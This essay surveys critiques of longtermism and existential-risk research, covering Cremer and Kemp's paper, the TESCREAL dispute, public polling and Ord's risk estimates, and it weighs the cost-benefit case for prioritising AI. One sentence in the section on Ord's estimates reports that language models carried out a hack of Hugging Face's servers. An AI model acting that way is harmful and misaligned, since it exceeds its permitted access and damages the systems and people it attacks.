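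Cremer and Kemp also criticize expected-value reasoning. In a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, a stranger claims to be a wizard and offers Pascal 1,000 quadrillion happy days in exchange for his wallet. The stranger is almost certainly lying, but the reward is so large that even a tiny chance he is telling the truth gives the exchange a positive expected value. Cremer and Kemp argue that anyone who assigns astronomical value to the future can similarly be persuaded to worry about any far-fetched threat to it. They suggest ignoring threats that fall below some probability threshold or fail a plausibility test.

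One commenter replied that a probability threshold would also imply that most Americans shouldn't vote, because in most states a single vote has less than a one-in-ten-million chance of deciding the election. But we can estimate that chance from past elections, and we have no similar record for wizards. A test based on the quality of the evidence would let us vote and still refuse to hand a wizard our wallets. It might also lead us to ignore superintelligence, which has no precedent either, so it would not be neutral in the dispute about AI.

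### Emergency powers

Cremer and Kemp also argue that studying existential risk could make the world more dangerous. Governments often respond to a threat by suspending the ordinary limits on their power, a response Kemp calls the "stomp reflex". They can justify suspending more of those limits when the threat is larger, and extinction is the largest threat.

The Patriot Act, passed 45 days after the attacks of September 11, 2001, allowed the US government to detain migrants indefinitely without prosecuting them. Nuclear weapons are a closer precedent, since people already feared that they could destroy civilisation. Fear of a sudden attack led the United States to give the president alone the power to launch them. That fear also led to a system of military secrecy that weakened democratic control without clearly making anyone safer.

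Cremer and Kemp also cite a study of natural disasters, in which more people died where governments used more emergency powers, even after the researchers controlled for the severity and size of the disaster. This correlation has other possible explanations. For example, a badly run government may rely on emergency powers and also be bad at rescuing people.

Their main example from within the field is Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis" of 2019. Bostrom supposed that some future invention might by default devastate civilisation, perhaps because anyone could use it as a weapon of mass destruction. He considered making everyone wear a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, so that officials could watch for people preparing an attack and send the police. In 2002, he had argued that if a country insisted on developing machines that could destroy the biosphere, other countries might be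 justified in striking first.

Cremer and Kemp describe a trap in which surveillance is the only option left, because Bostrom considers giving up technological development hardly realistic and thinks it would be a catastrophe in its own right.

Commenters on the Forum thought this unfair to Bostrom. He doesn't claim to know that the hypothesis is true, and he warns that mass surveillance could protect despots and that a world government might never allow anyone to try a better system. Cremer answered that how readers take Bostrom's work matters more than what he intended. Bostrom published the paper in a policy journal and included a box of policy implications. In a magazine article, he also told readers with influence over policing or global governance that fundamental changes "might be the only way" to stabilise civilisation.

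The commenters are right that Cremer and Kemp's summary leaves out an important condition. Cremer's worry about careless or ambitious readers is still reasonable, but it applies to anyone who warns of a great danger, including climate scientists. Kemp seems to accept this. In an exchange about his work on climate catastrophe, Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) argued in *Reply to Ruhl and Craig* that the assessment and governance of extreme climate risks must also be legitimate and democratic.

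### What the public thinks

The argument from representation starts from the fact that extinction would affect everyone, while the people who study it have unusual views. In a survey of philosophers that Cremer and Kemp cite, 23.6% identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that judge actions by their results, and only some consequentialists are total utilitarians. When the World Transhumanist Association surveyed its members in 2007, about 90% of the 760 respondents were men, and the median age was in the early thirties.

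The membership survey covers only people who joined a transhumanist association, so it doesn't show how many others would like a much longer life or a better memory. Cremer and Kemp admit that nobody had asked the wider public. They also report two psychological studies of lay people's moral views. In one, participants' judgments about extinction sometimes matched the arguments of existential risk researchers, but this depended heavily on the framing of the question. In the other, participants supported adding future people to the world only in some contexts. The techno-utopian package is probably rare, as Cremer and Kemp believe, but the public doesn't simply reject longtermist ideas.

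They argue that relying on a single moral theory is risky, especially when its supporters have influence, because nobody knows which theory is correct. They don't claim that an unpopular view must be false. If advice based on an unusual theory goes wrong, people who never accepted the theory will suffer too. By 2021, existential risk had appeared in a report by the UN secretary-general on his vision for the organisation, and the British prime minister, Boris Johnson, had referred to Ord.

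They add that diverse groups make better judgments, citing Lu Hong and Scott Page, who used mathematics and simulations to show that a varied group of problem-solvers can outperform a group of individually better ones. This supports bringing more disciplines into the study of how catastrophes happen. It is less relevant to what kind of future we should want, because people who disagree about that aren't trying to solve the same problem.

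Newer polling on which dangers people think of is relevant to whether AI gets too much attention. In *British public perception of existential risks*, Elsey and Moss (2024) asked 1,452 adults in Great Britain to name, without a list to choose from, the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. They weighted the answers to match the adult population and compared the results with a 2023 YouGov poll in which people chose up to three causes from a list.

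| Cause of extinction | Named without a list, 2024 | Chosen from a list, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 58% | 38% |
| Nuclear war or weapons (2024 figure includes other weapons of mass destruction) | 42% | 55% |
| Pandemics | 37% | 29% |
| Asteroids and other cosmic events | 25% | 20% |
| AI | 9% | 17% |

YouGov's respondents chose about two causes each, while nearly everyone in the 2024 survey named three, so most of YouGov's percentages should be lower than the 2024 survey's. But its figure for AI is almost twice as high. Elsey and Moss suggest that people may find the danger from AI plausible once someone mentions it, or may have already thought of it but worried about sounding silly.

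These polls don't measure how likely people think any of the dangers are. Someone who names climate change first may still consider extinction very improbable. Rethink Priorities, the research group where Elsey and Moss work, had earlier asked Americans how likely AI was to cause extinction by 2100. The median answer was about 15%, although the most common answer was about 1%. That was a different country and a different question, but it suggests that people can take a danger seriously without thinking of it first.

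Neither poll measures the danger itself. Most respondents have no special knowledge of pathogens or machine learning, and the order in which threats come to mind probably depends a lot on the news. Cremer and Kemp mention complaints that the public is far too cautious about nuclear power and genetically modified organisms. They cite these complaints as evidence that ordinary people care about catastrophic risks, but the complaints also illustrate how far public concern can differ from expert estimates.

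Polls are more useful when people report their own values. Pollsters could ask how much risk people would accept in exchange for faster medical progress, or whether they would wear a freedom tag. The 9% figure is weak evidence that researchers overrate the danger from AI, but anyone proposing a costly law to prevent human extinction from AI should consider that, at least in 2024, most British voters had other dangers in mind.

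### Four subjects and a citizens' assembly

Cremer and Kemp would divide the field into four subjects. In "extinction ethics", philosophers would study how bad it would be for humanity to end, and why. In "existential ethics", they would study which forms of society are good or bad, now and in the far future. The other two subjects are the causes of global catastrophes and the causes of extinction, which scientists could investigate without settling the ethical questions.

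Separating risk analysis from longtermist values would often help. Two people who disagree about whether digital minds matter could still work together to estimate the chance that an engineered virus kills everyone. Cremer and Kemp accept that some values will remain in any risk analysis and want researchers to state them openly. But deciding how to spend money still requires ethical judgments, because we can't compare a small chance of extinction with a likely famine until we have decided how much worse extinction would be.

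The separation also wouldn't necessarily make AI a lower priority. Researchers who studied only extinction would no longer have to treat technological stagnation as a catastrophe, but they would also exclude permanent dystopias and collapses that leave survivors. They would still study engineered pathogens and misaligned AI, because either might kill everyone. Attention would spread to other problems only if researchers also took up Cremer and Kemp's proposal to study global catastrophes and how they contribute to one another.

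Cremer and Kemp also want the field to include more disciplines, nationalities and moral outlooks, because analytic philosophers at a few elite universities currently dominate its upper levels. They want deliberative assemblies, in which ordinary citizens discuss the issues before voting, to review the policies that researchers recommend. Citizens' assemblies on climate change have proposed far-reaching measures, including laws against the large-scale destruction of ecosystems. They think such assemblies would block the worst ideas, since ordinary people would almost never agree to sacrifice a billion lives for a tiny improvement in the odds of an intergalactic utopia.

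Some effective altruists answer that people with minority moral views should specialise, so that everyone can concentrate on what matters most to them. Total utilitarians and strong longtermists care far more about extinction than most people do, so we should expect them to be over-represented among those who study it, just as people with other values are over-represented in other fields. This is a reasonable defence of an unrepresentative research group, but a weaker one of letting that group decide on surveillance or the pace of technology, since those decisions affect people with other values just as much. Supporters of specialisation say that democratic governments will consult those people anyway. Cremer and Kemp are less confident, because a small group of experts can reach ministers so easily.

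Another reply is that most of the field's current priorities don't depend on techno-utopian ethics. Many moral views give us reasons to prevent nuclear war, engineered pandemics, severe climate change and an AI catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp agree that most moral theories condemn extinction. The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, whom they cite, thinks extinction would be wrong because of the suffering and psychological trauma it could cause, not because billions of possible people would never be born. Someone with her view could work on the same threats as a longtermist, but would have no reason to value preventing extinction millions of times more than preventing a disaster that kills most people.

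Commenters also complained that the paper ignores future generations, who can't attend an assembly or vote. If many more people will live in the future than are alive today, considering only present voters leaves out most of the people a decision affects. This is a real gap in the proposal, but longtermists can't claim to have filled it, because future people haven't chosen them as representatives either. An assembly could at least be required to hear the case for future people and publish its reasons.

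### The dispute over the paper's reception

In the Forum post announcing the paper, Cremer said that the two of them had lost sleep, friends, collaborators and mentors by writing it. More than 20 people had reviewed it over 28 versions, about half of them chosen because they were likely to disagree. According to Cremer, some reviewers said the field already welcomed criticism and then tried to prevent publication, largely because they feared offending donors. Senior scholars told the pair privately that criticising central figures could cost their institutions money from funders such as Open Philanthropy. Other people thanked them but didn't want to be named.

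Several funders replied in public. MacAskill apologised for what they had been through and offered to help people who wanted to write serious critiques. A representative of Open Philanthropy said that whoever had warned them about funders had not spoken for the foundation. The head of EA Funds, another grant-maker in the movement, said the organisation was interested in paying for such work.

These replies are some evidence that the fears were exaggerated, and Cremer had said that the pair didn't know whether the fears were justified. But researchers who expect to be punished will keep quiet even if they are wrong, and it is hard to check whether private funding decisions match public promises. Cremer did not name the people who tried to stop the paper, so outsiders can't verify that part of the account.

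Other commenters said that the paper was badly argued. One popular comment complained that it covered too much, often asserted problems without demonstrating them, and left out the case for differential technological development. Cremer answered that they had meant to list open questions, much like a research agenda, and that nobody expected the field's standard texts to answer every objection. It is understandable that a critique of a whole approach is broad, but if the paper says it is unclear why anyone prefers differential development to a ban, it should include the reasons that supporters of differential development give.

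Another dispute began when Torres revealed having co-authored an earlier version of the paper. Some commenters called the failure to disclose this deceptive, because Torres was by then a hostile and widely distrusted critic of the movement. Cremer explained that Torres and Kemp had written a very early draft, and that she was invited to join them in December 2020. She and Kemp later parted from Torres because they wanted a different tone and content, and because Torres had already published much of the draft as a short book. She also acknowledged that she and Kemp had worried about how effective altruists would react to Torres's name.

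Cremer said the final paper was completely different and cited Torres where it drew on Torres's work. The two critiques are still not wholly independent, since they partly grew out of the same draft. That history doesn't affect whether Ord's definition is circular or whether emergency powers are dangerous.

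## How longtermists answer the TESCREAL critique

The TESCREAL acronym and Torres's essays drew different replies from those Cremer and Kemp received. Some longtermists attack the label, some say that Torres misquotes people, and some defend a version of longtermism that doesn't involve posthumans. A good answer to one part of the critique may not answer the rest. Even if TESCREAL is a bad label, longtermists might still care too little about disasters from which humanity would recover.

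### Disagreement inside the bundle

Brennan starts with two men whom Gebru and Torres count as TESCREALists. Yudkowsky wants AI research to stop indefinitely, because nobody yet knows how to make AGI safe. Andreessen believes that AI will be the most beneficial invention in history, and that people who delay it are to blame for the deaths of starving people and sick children it could have helped. No government could satisfy both men, so knowing that someone is a TESCREAList tells us very little about what they want done about AI.

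Brennan grants that the two men both think human minds aren't unique, the future will soon get very strange, AI will do a lot to shape it, and our descendants should spread across the stars. A medieval peasant listening to Republicans and Democrats would notice that both want to elect their leaders, and might find "liberal democracy" a useful name for what they share. TESCREAL can help outsiders in the same way. But Brennan objects that Torres treats the premises of a conversation as the beliefs of everyone in it. An effective altruist may worry about advanced AI and have no interest in transhumanism.

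Torres denies making this mistake. In a list of answers for readers sceptical of the acronym, Torres wrote that belonging to one of the seven groups doesn't make anyone a TESCREAList, and that an effective altruist who works only on poverty or animal welfare isn't one. This limit is sensible, but it is still unclear whether the label covers someone who works on AI because she wants the people alive now to survive. She may have the same employer and donors as Bostrom's admirers without sharing their hopes.

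James Hughes and Eli Sennesh go further in their essay *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL*, calling TESCREAL a left-wing conspiracy theory that lumps together philosophies with incompatible tenets. Hughes directs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, a think tank sympathetic to both technology and the left, and Sennesh is a researcher at Vanderbilt University. They don't object to futurism as such. In a 2025 episode of the podcast Bungacast, *Are We Living in Fast Times*, they discussed the acronym's flaws, the limits of "bourgeois futurism" and what an alternative might be.

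Some views in the bundle are incompatible. The Extropians were libertarians, but Yudkowsky, whom Globaia lists among them, now supports a drastic restriction on the market, a treaty that would permit military strikes on countries developing AI, even if they had nuclear weapons.

Calling the critique a conspiracy theory is still too strong. Conspiracy theorists usually allege a secret plan, while Gebru and Torres cite donations and memberships that anyone can look up. Bostrom and Yudkowsky also do fit most of the labels. The accusation is fairer as a complaint about evidence. Accelerationists and doomers want opposite policies, yet Torres puts them in one tradition, and it isn't obvious what disagreement would count against the TESCREAL bundle.

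*Against TESCREALISM*, a blog essay, makes the simpler objection that anything could be discredited by grouping it with bad things and condemning the whole group. Most of the seven movements in the acronym do have something in common, so this objection isn't decisive. Cosmism is the hardest to justify including. Oliver Habryka of LessWrong has said, "I've never in my life met a cosmist." The philosopher Seth Lazar worries instead that the acronym leaves out strands in the history of AI that don't fit the story. He also called it highly polemical. Torres answered that being polemical is "in the eye of the beholder", which doesn't address the missing history.

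The TESCREAL label helps describe the intellectual background of some of the people behind AGI, though it is poor at predicting what any one of them believes. But Torres's criticism of longtermists' priorities doesn't depend on the label, since Torres was already making it in 2021, two years before the acronym existed.

### What Bostrom wrote about survivable disasters

Avital Balwit, then a researcher at Bostrom's institute, replied to two essays that Torres published in 2021. She mainly argues that Torres leaves out words that change a passage's meaning. Torres quotes Bostrom as calling the reduction of existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four", but Bostrom's sentence begins "For standard utilitarians". According to Balwit, Bostrom was working out the implications of a view he doesn't hold.

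Torres replied that the criticism was aimed at the view rather than at Bostrom, and that most of the case for longtermism rests on total utilitarianism anyway. That may be so, but anyone who reads only the shortened sentence will misunderstand what Bostrom was claiming. Later in the same reply, Torres used the phrase again without the qualifier.

Another disputed passage is more revealing because it concerns the disasters that Torres says longtermists neglect. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom compares a collapse of global civilisation from which people might recover with a catastrophe that permanently ends humanity's prospects. He writes that, from the perspective of humanity as a whole, the collapse is "a potentially recoverable setback: a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind". Torres concluded that for longtermists the harm to actual people hardly matters compared with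 the vast future.

Balwit points to Bostrom's next sentence, which Torres left out. In it, Bostrom says that the two outcomes differ in kind, but that in our moral and practical attitudes "perhaps we should simply view both as unimaginably bad outcomes". Torres answered that this remark has almost no influence on Bostrom's thought as a whole, and cited the philosopher Peter Singer in support. Singer thought Bostrom used harsh language about helping the global poor when he warned that altruism is too scarce for us to "fritter it away on a plethora of feel-good projects of suboptimal efficacy".

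Balwit is right about this passage. Bostrom describes how a collapse would look on a very long timescale, then immediately suggests that we should not feel that way about it. But he hedges the suggestion with "perhaps", and it doesn't help anyone choose between preventing a collapse and preventing extinction. If we viewed both as unimaginably bad and left it there, we'd have no reason to put extinction first. Elsewhere Bostrom clearly does put it first, by a wide margin. So Torres misreports Bostrom's attitude to a collapse but is roughly right about his ranking.

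The philosopher Nick Beckstead suggested in his doctoral thesis that saving a life in a rich country might matter more than saving one in a poor country, other things being equal, because of the effects on future generations. Torres claimed that the passage could be used to show that longtermism supports white supremacy. Balwit replied that Beckstead thinks all lives have the same value in themselves, and that other things aren't equal, since donations go further in poor countries. Beckstead had also given thousands of dollars to fight global poverty while he was a graduate student earning about $20,000 a year. Torres welcomed the donations but said that a theory that reaches such a conclusion even in principle has gone seriously wrong. This context shows that Beckstead wasn't indifferent to the poor, but it doesn't address Torres's objection to the principle.

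Brennan thinks much of what shocks Torres is ordinary moral philosophy. Philosophers invent repugnant cases to find where our principles and intuitions conflict, and most of them ignore the results when they leave the classroom. Torres answers that people who study existential risk aim to change what governments do, so we can't treat their arguments as exercises.

The mathematician Olle Häggström, who supports longtermism, has described how calculating expected future lives could go wrong. In his example, the head of the CIA tells the US president that a lunatic somewhere in Germany is building a doomsday weapon and has a one-in-a-million chance of wiping out humanity. If 10^16 people could live in the future, the expected loss is 10 billion lives, more than a hundred times the population of Germany. A president who trusted the arithmetic might decide to kill everyone in the country.

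One longtermist reply is that the president would have miscalculated, because a nuclear attack on Germany could start a wider war. Brennan adds that human reason is fallible, so a person who believes a genocide is justified is far more likely to be mistaken than right. These are good reasons not to bomb Germany, but unlike a plain rule against killing innocent people, they depend on the president making sensible estimates under pressure. Brennan acknowledges that effective altruists find it hard to name a principled point at which to "get off the crazy train", their phrase for refusing to follow an argument any further.

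### Longtermism without posthumans

Torres has argued that longtermists' idea of humanity's "potential" amounts to transhumanism, space settlement and something close to total utilitarianism. Longtermists reply that this confuses one version of their view with the view itself. The minimal version needs only the three usual premises: that future people matter, that there may be very many of them and that we can affect their lives. Someone could accept all three and hope only that humanity has a very long, peaceful and fairly equal future on Earth.

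*Response to Torres' 'The Case Against Longtermism'* accepts many of Torres's criticisms of Bostrom but argues that newer work, especially Ord's *The Precipice* and the writings of MacAskill and the philosopher Hilary Greaves, doesn't have the same problems. Torres disagrees and criticises all three by name, along with Bostrom.

Ord's book contains sentences that sound transhumanist, such as "forever preserving humanity as it is now may also squander our legacy". Balwit stresses the word "forever". She takes Ord to mean that we shouldn't deprive later generations of the choice of whether to change, and his proposal for a Long Reflection supports this reading. Her reading fits Bostrom less well, because he counts a permanent failure to reach technological maturity as an existential catastrophe even if everyone was content to stop.

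Even the minimal version ranks extinction far above disasters that humanity would survive, if each life that never happens counts as a loss. If eight billion people live on Earth at any time, each for 80 years, and this goes on for another 200,000 years, which is modest for a typical species, there will be 20 trillion future people. Extinction is then about 20,000 times as bad as a disaster that kills a billion people and leaves the rest to recover, so cutting the chance of extinction by one in 20,000 would be worth as much as preventing the disaster. This is far less extreme than the one in ten million that follows from 10^16 future people, but it's still a very steep ranking, and it involves no computer simulations or distant planets.

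The result changes if future people count only if they will exist. Torres holds a view of this kind, on which we shouldn't leave nuclear waste for people who will be alive in 5,000 years, but we don't harm anyone by failing to bring people into existence. Extinction would then be terrible because it would kill eight billion people, eight times as many as the disaster. The disaster could even be worse than extinction if it damaged the climate and made life worse for everyone who came later, because trillions of real people would have a complaint, whereas extinction would leave nobody to have one.

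"Future people matter" is therefore an ambiguous premise, and Torres is right to emphasize this. In one of Torres's examples, a man hides a bomb that will kill a million people in 1,000 years, and a woman invents something that will stop a million people from being born in 1,000 years. If the lost welfare is the same, anyone who only adds up welfare has to judge the two acts equally bad, which Torres finds absurd.

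Balwit appeals to other intuitions. If everyone on Earth turned out to be sterile, she thinks it would be bad not only because people who wanted children would grieve, but also because there would be nobody left to hear music or laugh at a joke. She borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's comparison between a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and one that kills everyone. The survivors of the first war might repopulate the world within a few thousand years, but after the second it would stay empty. Torres replies that nobody mourns the countless people who could have been born in the past and weren't.

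It's possible to agree with both of them and think that an empty world would be a great loss, but that each person who is never born doesn't add to it as a death would. Someone who believes this will still consider extinction worse than a recoverable disaster, but has no formula for how much worse. The size of the difference matters a great deal for priorities, because a person who thinks extinction is ten times as bad will spend far more on famine and war than one who thinks it's 20,000 times as bad.

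Separating longtermism from transhumanism is a good answer to the charge that longtermists as such want to replace our species, but a poor one to the complaint about survivable disasters, which depends much more on how one counts people who might never be born. Longtermists can work on how good the future is as well as on whether there is one, and some now do.

### When an idea's history matters

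On eugenics, Balwit accuses Torres of something like the "genetic fallacy", the mistake of judging whether an idea is true by where it came from. Some doctors once ran trials on prisoners of war, she says, but that gives us no reason to distrust everyone who supports medical trials.

Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, make the same point about AI research. A community can have objectionable origins and develop in a valuable direction, or the reverse. They borrow the philosopher John Rawls's distinction between the concept of justice, which nearly everyone accepts, and people's detailed, conflicting conceptions of it. Someone can likewise accept the concept of AI safety but reject a conception of it that treats AGI as humanity's destiny. They want critics to identify which parts of the research agenda the ideology has influenced, and say this work still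 needs to be done.

*Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology* traces much of what Gebru and Torres say about the bundle to theological and political arguments of the early to mid twentieth century. Some of these were about postmillennialism, the Christian belief that a long golden age will come before Christ's return. Even if this genealogy is accurate, it doesn't show that Gebru and Torres are wrong about longtermists. But anyone who defends them by saying that an argument's origins don't make it wrong has to allow Bostrom the same defence.

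Torres also pointed out that Balwit worked at an institute run by Bostrom and so had a motive to defend him. That was a reason to check her quotations carefully, but Torres didn't dispute that the missing words were there, so her motive doesn't affect whether she was right about them.

An idea's history is more relevant when we can't check people's conclusions directly and have to rely on their judgment, as with estimates of the danger from AI. We usually trust a judgment more when many informed people share it, but if they came to the subject through the same few books and friends, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Bristow and colleagues report a related complaint from researchers who study AI's present harms. These researchers say that people who work on alignment are mostly highly educated white men from fairly affluent, secular backgrounds, so they may overlook social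 dangers or dismiss them as irrelevant.

Loi and colleagues think that longtermists neglect slower routes to collapse, in which governments violate rights and democracies decay. This neglect would be more plausible if longtermists came from a narrow range of backgrounds, but establishing it would require examining what they publish and fund, and then assessing how likely those slower routes are.

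History can also explain odd features of a definition. According to Torres, Bostrom's 2002 paper came out in a journal that had only just been renamed from the *Journal of Transhumanism*, which helps to explain why he defined several kinds of catastrophe in terms of posthumanity. It's reasonable to ask whether later writers kept that idea under another name. Cremer and Kemp ask this about Ord's word "potential", and they do so by reading his book.

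Torres's guess about motives is much weaker. Torres suggests that longtermism attracts wealthy white people because it gives them a reason not to care about suffering in poor countries. Beckstead's donations count against this in his case. Even if the guess were right about many other people, their motives wouldn't affect how bad extinction would be.

### Whether the dispute is really about facts

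Brennan answers the complaint about priorities directly. Ord puts the chance that climate change causes human extinction at about one in a thousand. If he is right, Brennan argues, longtermists have more reason than other people to fight climate change and should seriously consider a temporary ban on aeroplanes. In Brennan's view, longtermists put AI first only because they think it is more likely to kill everyone, and "the philosophy doesn't really enter into it."

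Whether this is true depends on how likely an AI catastrophe is. Suppose climate change will kill 100 million people now alive and also has Ord's one-in-a-thousand chance of ending humanity. Suppose also that AI might end humanity but will do no other harm. With eight billion people alive now and 20 trillion still to come, the expected losses are as follows.

| Chance that AI ends humanity | Lives counted | Expected loss from climate change | Expected loss from AI |
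|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | People alive now | 108 million | 800 million |
| 1 in 100 | People alive now | 108 million | 80 million |
| 1 in 100 | People alive now and later | About 20 billion | About 200 billion |

If the chance of an AI catastrophe is one in ten, AI comes first even for someone who cares only about the present. At one in a hundred, that person puts climate change first, while someone who also counts everyone who might live later still puts AI first. So the philosophy does matter when an AI catastrophe is fairly unlikely, because whether the 100 million deaths affect the ranking depends on it.

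In practice, longtermists don't follow such calculations strictly. Brennan compares large funders such as Open Philanthropy to people in an orchard, who get more by picking the easy apples from many trees than by stripping the tree with the most fruit. These funders therefore support some charities that help people now and some that mainly help people later. Brennan also expects a healthy, well-educated population to cope better with future dangers. Balwit adds that longtermists are deciding where the next dollar should go, not how society should divide all its money. When she wrote, philanthropists were giving $5 billion to $9 billion a year to climate work and roughly $200 million to longtermist causes. She thought almost all longtermists wanted society to spend much more on climate change.

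These replies show that longtermists aren't as single-minded as Torres suggests. But a funder who treats malaria only as an obstacle to humanity's long-term prospects still values the children who die of it mainly for their effect on the future. If the funder sets money aside for those children because their lives matter now, the reason for that spending isn't longtermist.

By the end of the essay, Brennan instead concludes that the disagreement is "entirely and exclusively about what the utopia ought to look like". Torres has called for humanity "to slow down or completely halt further technological innovation". Brennan replies that for most of history only half of all children lived to 15, compared with 96% today, and that premature babies and people on ventilators depend on our control over nature. This is a serious objection to a complete halt, but Brennan allows that Torres may have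 meant only the most dangerous technologies.

If the philosophy doesn't enter into the dispute, it's hard to see how the dispute can be entirely about utopia. Many people who want vaccines and ventilators but don't want to settle space still think longtermists give too little weight to famine and war. They would have to be persuaded about AI on other grounds, and many longtermists think the probability of a catastrophe within decades is high enough to persuade them.

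## The case for putting AI first

Effective altruists usually compare problems by scale, neglectedness and tractability. Scale is how much good solving the problem would do, and tractability is how much progress extra resources would bring. People who put AI first argue that it scores well on all three and is urgent because AGI may arrive within years.

In the usual formal version, the good that an extra dollar does is S × T × N, where S is the good done by solving 1% of the problem, T is the percentage of the problem that a 1% increase in resources would solve, and N is the percentage by which the extra dollar increases resources. An extra $1 million increases the resources of a $10 million field by 10% and those of a $10 billion field by 0.01%. If the two problems were equally large and tractable, the money would do a thousand times as much good in the smaller field. A terrible problem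 can still be a poor place to spend money, because T is zero if nobody knows how to make progress on it.

80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, made one of the clearest statements of the case in *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, which explained why it was turning most of its effort to AGI in 2025. It had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016. It now thought companies could plausibly build AGI by 2030, much sooner than most of its staff would have predicted five years earlier. It considered the risks significant and said fairly little work had gone into reducing them. It also saw a chance to influence AGI before laws and norms were in place.

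Short timelines make it more urgent to start work now, since research that takes ten years can't help with a system that arrives in five. But they also make the problem less tractable, because a student who starts training now may finish too late. Tractability is the least developed part of 80,000 Hours' case, because it gave no estimate of how much an extra worker would lower the risk.

80,000 Hours admitted that it was taking a bet, that other problems would become more neglected as a result, and that not everyone should work on AI. Every post in its newsletter from late September to the end of November 2026 concerned AI, including one that urged readers to spend 2027 working on AI safety (80,000 Hours, 2026). Under the S × T × N formula, each person who leaves biosecurity for AI makes the next person in biosecurity more valuable. AI could therefore stop being the top priority even if everyone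 still thought it was the greatest danger.

### Ord's estimates

The ranking by scale draws heavily on *The Precipice*, in which Ord gave his best guess of the chance that each hazard would cause an existential catastrophe within a hundred years. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a February 2024 talk, he restated four of these estimates and discussed how the dangers had changed.

| Hazard | Estimate in 2020 | Direction by 2024 | Some of Ord's reasons |
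|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | Down | Emissions are well below the worst path, and extreme sensitivity to carbon dioxide looks less likely |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | Up | The war in Ukraine, a probable arms race and a collapse in funding for arms-control work |
| Pandemics | 1 in 30 | Unclear | Vaccines arrive faster, but spending on defence is weak and AI may help people make pathogens |
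| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | Unclear | Governments pay more attention, but the largest companies are racing one another |

Ord gave no new estimates because he had rounded most of the old ones to the nearest factor of ten and thought none had changed by that much.

Shulman and Thornley explain in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that Ord's 10% figure for AI is the product of two guesses. He thought there was a 50% chance of human-level AGI by 2120, and a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe if it was built. Anyone who has since become certain that AGI is coming, but still accepts the 20%, should double his estimate. Someone who thinks the chance of catastrophe from AGI is only 2% would get a fifth of Ord's figure, even if they were certain AGI was coming.

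These numbers are judgments, and they already allow for serious efforts to reduce the risks. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* quotes Ord's warning that they are meant "to show the right order of magnitude". By that standard, AI clearly ranks above climate change and nuclear war, because its estimated risk is a hundred times as high as either. It is only three times as high as the estimate for pandemics, and the estimates are too rough to establish a difference that small.

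The gap between AI and nuclear war also depends heavily on the definition of existential risk. Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war in the next century at about 5%. He puts the existential risk from nuclear war at only one in 1,000, because he knew of no scientific pathway by which a war fought with current arsenals would cause extinction. Shulman and Thornley nevertheless expect a nuclear war between the United States and Russia to kill billions. On these figures, someone mainly concerned with preventing billions of deaths, whether or not humanity recovers, would rate the risk from AI, at 10%, about twice as high as the risk from nuclear war. Even that comparison understates the relative risk from AI, because Ord's 10% leaves out AI disasters from which humanity would recover.

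Ord's discussion of AI is more dated than the rest of his talk. In 2020 he had mostly considered agents, systems that choose actions in pursuit of a goal, because the leading research then used game-playing programs. By 2024 the leading systems were language models, which learn from human writing and aren't inherently agents. Ord found this somewhat reassuring, although he expected people to build powerful agents out of them. Developers have since done so. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) mentions a hack of the servers of Hugging Face, an AI company, that language models carried out.

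### A danger to people now alive

Some supporters make the case without mentioning distant descendants. Alexander (2022), in *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”*, cited a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who gave transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2031 and 50% by 2052. Alexander, a blogger popular with effective altruists, told readers under about 50 that unaligned AI "might kill you and everyone you know". He said the same of pandemics and nuclear war, because most projects longtermists fund in those areas aim to prevent disasters in the next 10 to 30 years.

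Alexander acknowledges that longtermists will sometimes choose differently from other people. In his example, we can either lift a billion people out of poverty for certain, or have a 1% chance of preventing a nuclear war that would kill all ten billion people on Earth. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, both options are worth 100 million lives to someone who counts only people alive at the time. A longtermist would much prefer the chance of preventing the war, because they also count everyone who would otherwise never be born.

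Alexander thinks such close choices are rare in practice. He estimates that cutting the chance of an apocalypse by one in a million is worth as much as saving 7,000 people alive today, which a donor could do for about $30 million through the most effective health charities. He suspects that spending $30 million on existential risk would reduce it by much more than one in a million. If he is right, AI could be a better use of money than malaria nets even for a donor who gives no weight to the future; otherwise, only donors who also count future generations would have a reason to prefer it. He concedes that nobody can reliably calculate probabilities this small, so it is hard to tell which donors should switch.

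In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) gives a recent version of the argument from present lives. If mathematicians could reduce the probability that AI causes extinction by 0.1%, they would save over eight million lives in expectation. Gowers is a mathematician who until recently worried more about climate change. He joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical research on AI safety because he didn't know how worried he should be about AI.

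Shulman and Thornley give a more detailed calculation that covers AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war together. It is based on the cost-benefit analysis that governments already use for roads and pollution. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people, a much higher threshold than a tenth of humanity.

1. They take Ord's estimates of 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. If the risks are independent, the chance of avoiding all of them for a century is 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 83%. That leaves a 17% risk of catastrophe.
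2. If the risk is the same in every decade, it is about 1.85% over the next ten years. A catastrophe would kill at least five of every nine people, so an average American has about a 1% chance of dying in one during the decade. This is roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.
3. They propose a set of measures that includes monitoring wastewater for new pathogens, controlling nuclear arms and funding AI safety research. They estimate that these would cost less than $400 billion over ten years and cut the risk of catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.
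4. Among 330 million Americans, this cut would save at least 181,500 lives in expectation. The US Department of Transportation's lowest value for a life is $7 million, which makes the benefit $1.27 trillion. Discounting that by 7% a year for ten years leaves $646 billion.

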